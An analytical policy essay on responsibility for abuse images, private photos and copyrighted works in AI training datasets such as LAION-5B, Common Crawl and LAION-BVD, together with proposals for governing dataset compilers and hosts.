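Amazon did better than LAION at prevention because it checked its data before using it, but it made its work harder for others to check. Stanford's figures give outsiders a reason to doubt LAION's claim that 2,236 was an upper bound. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for testing the accounts of Amazon or the other large developers. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible abuse images in their training data. Anthropic said it scanned its data but had not reported any, and Meta said it scanned its data but wouldn't say whether it had found any.

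Ranking companies by the number of matches they report would be a mistake, because a company that searches carefully and reports everything will look worse than one that barely searches.

### The "data laundering" argument

In September 2022 the writer and technologist Andy Baio accused AI companies of "data laundering". In his account, a company gives money or computing power to a university or nonprofit, which collects other people's work for research. The researchers publish the dataset, and the company uses it to build a commercial product. People who object then face a company that didn't collect the material and researchers who didn't sell anything.

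One of Baio's examples was Make-A-Video, Meta's video generator. *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos* (Willison, 2022) describes a search engine Willison built for 10 million preview clips from the stock library Shutterstock that Meta had apparently used. Researchers at the University of Oxford had gathered the clips. Baio's other main example was Stable Diffusion, which relied on LAION.

LAION's history partly fits the argument. Hugging Face made a one-off donation in 2021. Then Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, joined the group's chat server and offered to pay for computing, without conditions. He planned to start an AI business and wanted to train its product on LAION's data. Schuhmann says the volunteers were sceptical, but after about four weeks they got computing that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque's company, Stability AI, later trained Stable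 Diffusion on LAION's data and hired two of its researchers. By April 2023 it was seeking a valuation of $4 billion.

A company with a commercial plan did support the nonprofit whose data it needed, and it got the data very cheaply. But the project was the volunteers' idea. Schuhmann says he started it because he feared that a few companies would control AI, and that he has since turned down job offers to stay independent. LAION had already collected millions of image-text pairs before Mostaque got involved. A Hamburg court also looked at LAION's links to AI companies and found no decisive influence.

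Using LAION's data didn't shield AI companies very well from lawsuits either. Artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney, another maker of image generators, and the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over what it said were 12 million of its pictures. Both suits named LAION as the source of the data, but LAION was not a defendant in either. Money laundering hides where money came from, but Stability AI said openly that it had used LAION's data, which helped artists find their pictures in it.

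Part of Baio's argument is still important. A company can get data cheaply and leave a small nonprofit to deal with many of the complaints, even if nobody planned it.

### Who pays for Common Crawl

News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), sent by the trade body in April, demands deletion, repeats the laundering charge and points to Common Crawl's donors. For most of its history, Common Crawl received hardly any money from AI companies. Card's *Financing Common Crawl* examines its tax filings from 2007 to 2022 and finds about $4 million from its founder, Gil Elbaz, $155,000 from Microsoft and no other contributions. OpenAI used the archive to train GPT-3 in 2020, about three years before its first recorded gift to Common Crawl, so that gift can't have paid for collecting the pages GPT-3 learned from.

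That changed in 2023. According to Common Crawl Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, its tax return for that year, OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each. Together they supplied

$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}297{,}751}\approx 39\%$$

of all contributions, the same amount as Elbaz's family foundation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed many AI companies, gave another $100,000.

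Elbaz's foundation again gave $500,000 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*. This was about a third of that year's total. The News Media Alliance calculates that more than 60% of the total came from donors linked to leading AI companies or data brokers. The category is broad, but over half of its money came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation, which the alliance connects with Google.

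Skrenta replied in 2025 that donations from AI companies and others were a "small fraction of our overall operating needs" and that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. The tax return casts doubt on the first claim. Common Crawl spent $600,149 in 2023, so the $500,000 from OpenAI and Anthropic would have covered 83% of that year's spending.

Skrenta may have been counting costs that don't appear in the return. He told The Atlantic that running Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Amazon hosts the archive through a sponsorship programme for open data, as IIPC's *Common Crawl Foundation* notes. At about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, roughly Amazon's usual price for large customers, storing 9 petabytes would cost around $2.2 million a year. If we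 add that to the 2023 spending, the share from OpenAI and Anthropic falls to about 18%. But this makes Common Crawl look more dependent on AI developers, because Amazon is one too. (Amazon was already hosting the data in 2011, long before chatbots, so it can't have started for their sake.)

There is no evidence against Skrenta's second claim, that donors have no control, but donors can influence Common Crawl without giving orders. The News Media Alliance wants Common Crawl to ban the use of its archive for AI. If Common Crawl agreed, it could lose more than half its donations, and its staff know this without OpenAI telling them. Publishers therefore have good reason to want an independent check on how Common Crawl handles their requests, even if everyone there is acting in good faith.

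### What people in the data can obtain

The people affected want different things. An abused child needs the pictures to stop circulating, while a publisher may be content with a licence fee. The table shows what each can realistically get:

| | From a compiler | From a host | From a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of abuse | Removal of known images from later versions | Removal of illegal files, but often not of models trained on them | Cleaner data for future models |
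| Child in a family photograph | Removal of the entry, if someone finds it | Little, unless someone identifies the file | Very little once training is over |
| Artist | Removal of links to particular works | Removal of copied files | Possibly payment, through a licence or lawsuit |
| Publisher | An end to new crawling, but no proven deletion of old pages | Removal of copied text | A licence fee, a promise not to train, or damages |

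Nobody can remove what every model has learned from the pictures, which is what the first two groups would most want. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that Stable Diffusion was already on many people's own machines and that "we can't take that back" (Fortune, 2023). Stability AI replied that it hosts only filtered versions and that its filters keep unsafe content from reaching the model. Such filtering can help with new models but doesn't change the copies people already have.

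Artists and publishers can hope for compensation from an AI company, but not from a compiler. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its library of pirated books, or about $3,000 per book. Common Crawl had total assets of $1.47 million at the end of 2024, which would cover about 490 books at that rate. A large award against it would probably close the archive and leave most claimants with nothing.

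Compilers are more useful to artists and publishers as a source of evidence, as Books3 was for authors. If complaints drive compilers to close their datasets, artists and publishers will lose some of their best evidence against the companies that can afford to pay.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

One way to assign responsibility is to ask who caused the harm. For an abuse image, that is first the abuser and whoever posted the picture. LAION then spread the link, and Stability AI chose to train on the dataset that contained it. Under this principle, each is responsible for their own part, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame when several parties could each have stopped the harm. Developers can't pass all the blame back to LAION, because LAION had advised against using the dataset in products.

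Another approach is to hold whoever profits responsible, which puts nearly all the burden on developers. Card thinks the main direct beneficiaries of Common Crawl may turn out to be companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. It seems fair that those who make money from the data should pay for most of the repairs. But if profit were the only test, a volunteer could give away abuse images or pirated books and bear no responsibility.

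The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a third test in 1970, which is to put the burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. The answer depends on the harm:

| | Known abuse images | Private family photographs | Unlicensed articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | The abuser and uploader, then the compiler and developer | Whoever posted the picture, then the compiler and developer | The compiler that copied them and the developer that used them |
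| Who profits? | Mainly developers | Mainly developers | Mainly developers |
| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | The compiler, with a child protection group's help | Nobody, at present | The developer |

The compiler can check for known abuse images once for everyone. PPC Land reports that developers and researchers have made more than 50 training datasets from Common Crawl's archive. If the makers of each dataset had to check the same pictures, they would repeat the work more than 50 times, and one careless team would be enough to let the images through.

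Articles are different because publishers object to some uses but not others, and only the developer knows how it will use the text. Common Crawl takes a similar view. It argues, as Foppiano sets out, that copyright should regulate what an AI system communicates to the public rather than the act of reading. This position serves Common Crawl's interests and overlooks that Common Crawl also distributes copies. The position makes no sense for abuse images, because each new copy harms the child whatever anyone does with it.

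The cheapest-avoider test is awkward for LAION because unpaid volunteers would do the work while a company worth billions benefits. But a compiler can run the check, since it handles the data first, and the developers who profit can pay for it. The Mozilla Foundation also thinks compilers and developers share responsibility. It wants Common Crawl to be clearer about the limits of its data and more open about its governance, and suggests that Common Crawl could require developers who use the archive to credit it.

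None of the three principles helps the child in a family photograph much, because neither the parents nor the compiler can easily find the picture, and a developer that downloads the list knows even less about where the picture came from.

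## What would better governance of compilers require?

Better governance would let people find their material in a dataset, have it deleted from both the dataset and copies others have already downloaded, and have some say in what a compiler collects. No large open dataset seems to offer all of this. In 2022, BigScience, the research workshop behind the language model BLOOM, designed a system that came close, but it implemented only part of the design, and that part ended when the workshop did. The main obstacle is that a compiler can't delete other people's copies, so removal works only if users have promised to delete the material too and someone can enforce that promise.

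### BigScience's chain of contracts

More than 1,000 people from 60 countries took part in BigScience. They built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, to train BLOOM. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), three of the project's four data working groups dealt with governance, privacy and law.

*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out the governance group's design. A provider, such as a newspaper or an archive, supplies text to a host, which stores it and gives developers access under a contract. A central organisation writes standard contracts and brings together everyone's representatives, including lawyers and advocacy groups. Each contract passes on the conditions of the one before, so if a newspaper allows only research, the host has to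 hold developers to that.

Developers may not pass the data on, and the host can require them to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed period. Suppose the period is $T=6$ months, and a woman in Lyon gets her home address removed. A developer's old copy will contain the address until its next refresh. That is six months at most and, if requests arrive at random times, an average of

$$\frac{T}{2}=3\text{ months}$$

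Anyone who downloads an ordinary open dataset can spread copies of it. Jernite and colleagues argue that deletion means little unless users are unable to do this. If a contract barred developers from sharing the data, the host could sue a developer that broke the contract, or refuse to give that developer more data. But the contract wouldn't bind a company that gets the files from someone else, and a model that has already learned a person's address from the data keeps it even after the host deletes it from the dataset.

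BigScience did some of this. It made agreements with organisations that held data, and researchers had to apply for the full collection. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets everyone else search it. The tool shows passages of up to 128 words, hides the personal details its software recognises, and lets people flag a passage and explain what is wrong with it. Outsiders can check the data this way but can't practically rebuild it.

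But the flags were mainly meant for future research, and BigScience's governance structure "operated only for its duration". The woman in Lyon could find her address and report it, but nobody had a lasting duty to delete it. Handling removals requires staff for as long as people use the data, and a one-year workshop can't provide them.

### PD12M and replacement images

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes PD12M, a set of 12.4 million captioned images that the company Spawning released in 2024. Every image came with a label marking it as in the public domain or as one whose owner had given up copyright.

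Anyone browsing the images on Spawning's website can flag one for any reason. The image disappears from view at once, and after a review Spawning either restores it or replaces it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. For example, a photographer's heirs might show that a museum had wrongly labelled a picture of a harbour as public domain. Spawning would then swap in another harbour picture of similar size and quality, and record the change in a public log. The dataset stays the same size, and 1,000 replacements would affect only 0.008% of it.

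Hiding an image before reviewing it favours the person who complains, which seems right because a mistaken complaint does little harm if the image comes back a few days later. But someone could flag thousands of images in bad faith, so Spawning would need a way to deal with that. A public log would be unsafe for abuse images, because a compiler has to disguise which ones it removes.

Spawning prevented many problems by choosing its image sources carefully. It took images from museums, libraries and two sites with active volunteer moderators, and waited two weeks before copying new uploads from those two sites so that the moderators could check them. Its filters for sexual and derogatory content then flagged fewer than 0.05% of the 38 million images it collected. By comparison, LAION tagged about 3% of LAION-5B as sexual.

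Spawning also had an AI model write new captions from the pictures alone, so an original caption that named the children in a photograph would have been replaced.

Meyer and colleagues compare PD12M with eight other image datasets. They found no governance documents for four of these, and the other four had only narrow removal procedures for things like CSAM. They describe PD12M's governance as "community", but this overstates the public's role, because people can report images but Spawning decides what happens to them. PD12M's licence is permissive, so someone who downloaded the original version has no duty to update it. Google and Amazon supported the project with computing credits and free hosting.

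### Harvard's library books

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset made from Harvard Library books that Google had scanned. Of about 1.08 million volumes, Harvard released the text of the 983,004 that a library rights database lists as public domain. Microsoft and OpenAI funded the project with gifts, but Harvard decided what to release and on what terms.

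To get the text, users must accept a noncommercial licence and give their contact details. Harvard also held back the page scans at first, but offered to share them with researchers and libraries on request. Cargnelutti and colleagues hoped that this "minor friction" would encourage people to work with the library. Harvard can also use the contact details to tell users if it finds a volume that it should not have released.

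Harvard's licence is probably hard to enforce against anyone who hasn't accepted its terms. Nobody owns the copyright in a public-domain book, so in the United States Harvard would have to rely mainly on its contract with the person who accepted the terms. If that person posts the files on another site, a company that downloads them there hasn't agreed to Harvard's terms.

Harvard's library expects to look after its books for centuries, so it has more reason to keep correcting a dataset than a temporary project does. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a cleaned and annotated version of the same volumes, which the Harvard project published in August 2026. But Harvard also had an easy case, because about 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920 and few of the people named in it are alive to object. A compiler of recent news or family photographs would get far more complaints.

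### LAION's Big Video Dataset

LAION released its Big Video Dataset (LAION-BVD) in August 2026, two years after it reissued LAION-5B. Its compilers found 1.3 billion video addresses in Common Crawl's files (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026, *LAION-BVD*). They tried to download 130 million of the videos and got 80 million, totaling 13.5 million hours. About 97% came from YouTube and the rest from Vimeo and Dailymotion.

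The team added no safety filters when it collected the videos, reasoning that the three platforms already moderate harmful content. This is a weak reason for LAION to give, because social networks' own checks had missed some of the abuse images in LAION-5B. The paper does not mention any comparison with hash lists, which LAION had recommended to other compilers in 2024. YouTube's checks probably make the videos safer than random files from the open web, but YouTube also removes videos long after people upload them, and this does not delete LAION's copies.

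LAION could fix part of this cheaply by regularly checking which of the 80 million videos are no longer on their original platforms and deleting its copies. It would lose some harmless videos but respect the wishes of people who had taken their own videos down.

Moderation protects privacy even less, because platforms allow most home videos. The largest category in LAION-BVD is "People & Blogs", with 22% of the videos, or about 17.6 million. Many of these presumably show people, including children, who never agreed to be in a dataset.

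People also had little chance to refuse. A newspaper can block Common Crawl's crawler by name or network address, but LAION's team used 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which sends requests through ordinary home internet connections. Hochlehnert and colleagues say this was to ensure "robust access" to the videos. It also makes it hard for a platform to distinguish the collector from ordinary viewers and block it.

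LAION controls access to BVD-RAW much more tightly than it did to LAION-5B. LAION's *Access BVD-RAW* explains that researchers who want the full videos must name their institution, describe their project and accept terms of use. Once LAION approves a request, a data service called GRASS copies the chosen videos to the researcher's storage. The data is free, but GRASS may charge up to $2.50 per terabyte for the transfer. At roughly one gigabyte per hour of video, transferring the whole collection would cost up to about $34,000.

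Shorter clips, still frames and the list of addresses are on Hugging Face, according to LAION's *Dataset Versions*. One set of audio clips is available only for noncommercial research, and someone reviews each request by hand, according to Hugging Face's *Request access to BVD-A-1.7M*. These limits also suit the German research exception, which allows copies to be shared only in narrow circumstances.

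LAION will therefore know who has the full videos, and can write to them if it needs to remove one. It is less clear how a person who appears in a video can have it removed. The paper has no ethics section. The project's website, *LAION Big Video Dataset*, has a short ethics statement that limits the data to research, asks users to respect creators' rights and warns about bias, but it does not explain how to request removal. The person would have to turn to LAION's separate privacy policy or its general form for data protection requests.

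LAION's older rules don't fit its new dataset well. LAION says in its FAQ that any dataset containing images must be someone else's work, because LAION publishes only links. That is no longer true, since LAION-BVD includes frames, clips and whole videos. LAION also says there that a name in a caption is not personal data if the picture doesn't show the person. This seems to conflict with the GDPR, which lists names among the things that can identify someone.

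LAION has greatly tightened access since LAION-5B, but it screens content less than it did then, when it ran automatic filters. Germany's research ministry and the European Union, which helped pay for the work, could make future grants conditional on hash checks and a removal process.

### Trusts, commons and best practices

All four of these projects leave the main decisions to whoever runs the dataset. Several proposals would give outsiders more power:

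| Proposal | Who would pay? | Who would decide? | What would stop a developer from ignoring it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | Commercial developers, with a share of their revenue | Trustees acting for the public | Laws and checks on what developers train on |
| Governed commons | Members, donors or public funders | Members, including people affected by the data | Warnings, then loss of access to new data |
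| 2025 best practices | Each compiler and its funders | Each compiler | Only damage to its reputation |

Alan Chan, Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar proposed a public data trust in 2023. It would crawl the web on the public's behalf and license the data to commercial developers for a share of the revenue from their models. A hypothetical 1% share of $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million a year, about 77 times what Common Crawl spent in 2024.

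But the largest developers run their own crawlers and would have little reason to pay a trust for web pages unless the law made them. Publishers would probably object, because the trust would copy their articles and the public would get the money.

A smaller kind of data trust might be easier to start. People would choose to put their data under a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interests. A trust for photographers could search new datasets for its members' pictures and send one removal request for all of them. This kind of trust would help much less with family photographs, since few parents would think to join one.

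The idea of a governed commons comes from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed together for generations. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies Ostrom's work to AI and classifies projects by what they share and how they govern it. The paper distinguishes a commons from open access, where anyone can take what they like without rules. The original LAION-5B was close to open access, because anyone could download it without having to give anything back, and the people in the pictures had no vote on how it was run.

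A commons has a defined membership, and most of the people affected by its rules can help change them. It also has monitors, an inexpensive way to settle disputes, and penalties that start small and increase with repeated violations. If Common Crawl worked like this, developers, researchers and publishers might elect its board, and large developers would pay the most. A member that ignored publishers' opt-outs would get a warning the first time and lose access to new crawls the second time.

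Copying a dataset doesn't use it up the way fishing can deplete a fishery, but Garrido-Merchán argues that storing, documenting and maintaining it still draws on limited money and labour. Developers who use Common Crawl without contributing leave others to pay for that work.

Penalties are a bigger difficulty. A village can stop someone from catching its fish by banning them from its fishing grounds, but a developer that loses its membership keeps every file it has downloaded and loses only future data. That loss matters to a company that wants each month's new pages, but hardly at all to one that wants an old list of images. A commons would therefore suit Common Crawl better than LAION.

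The 2025 best practices are the easiest of the three to adopt. Mozilla and EleutherAI published them after a meeting of people who build open datasets. They encourage compilers to use openly licensed material, document where it came from, respect website owners' preferences and preserve the data for the long term. The practices are voluntary, and would have much more effect if funders, conferences or hosts made them a condition of support.

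### What hosts can do

A host can apply one rule to every compiler that uses its service. When Hugging Face disabled a user's copy of the original LAION-5B, the page stopped working for everyone, whether or not that user agreed.

Jernite and colleagues doubted that public dataset sites could govern data well. The person who uploads a dataset has to work out whether it is legal, often without the knowledge to do so, and the people in the data have no part in the decision. They called such sites "structurally unable to support the oversight and management" that their design needed. The criticism is fair for a host that leaves everything to its users, but a host can change its rules.

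Hugging Face could refuse to host a large web dataset unless the compiler named a contact person, answered removal requests by a fixed deadline and had checked any images against hash lists. It could also search its own site for copies and derivatives whenever a compiler removed something. Hugging Face would have to pay for some of this, but it already gives LAION free storage and can reasonably attach conditions.

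Hosts can also help removals reach existing copies. The research institute AI2 has an access form for a dataset of images and videos from Google Images and YouTube. Users who fill it in agree to follow any takedown request or instruction to delete images. If a host collected that promise and an email address from everyone who downloaded a dataset, the compiler could send them a list of records to delete. If the list included abuse images, the compiler would have to pad it with harmless records. Some users would ignore the email, but they would be breaking an agreement and could lose access to other datasets.

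Handling removal requests would cost fairly little. If a compiler got 1,000 requests a month and each took 15 minutes, the work would take 250 hours a month, or less than two full-time jobs. Unpaid volunteers would struggle with that, but a company that trains models on the data could easily pay for it.

A host can achieve only so much, because compilers can move to a more lenient host or share files by torrent. The host's staff would also be deciding what thousands of researchers may use, and their mistakes would affect all of those researchers. A host with this much power should publish the reasons for its decisions and let compilers appeal.

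### Access control and reproducible research

Researchers who want to repeat an experiment need the same data, and Jernite and colleagues note that this conflicts with removing records when people ask. For very large training sets, the conflict is small. About 30% of LAION-5B's links had died by late 2023, roughly two years after LAION collected them. That is an average of

$$\frac{0.30\times 5.85\text{ billion}}{24}\approx 73\text{ million}$$

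links a month. Next to that, a few thousand removals would hardly have made a difference.

A few missing pictures can change a model's score on a small test set. A compiler can reduce the problem by numbering its versions and, like Spawning, replacing what it removes. It could also keep the old version in a restricted archive for auditors, if the removed material is legal to keep.

It is harder to restrict access without shutting out critics. Human Rights Watch could look for children's photographs in LAION-5B only because the dataset was open. If every auditor has to apply to the compiler for access, the compiler gets to choose who checks its work.

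BigScience's search tool suggests a good compromise, in which anyone can search the data and report problems but only approved users can download all of it. Searching is harder with pictures and videos than with text. The owner of a YouTube channel can look up a video's address in LAION's public list, but a child in someone else's video doesn't know which address to look for. Searching by face would find the child, but it would also help a stalker find them. A compiler could instead let a data protection authority or a children's charity run face searches when a family asks.
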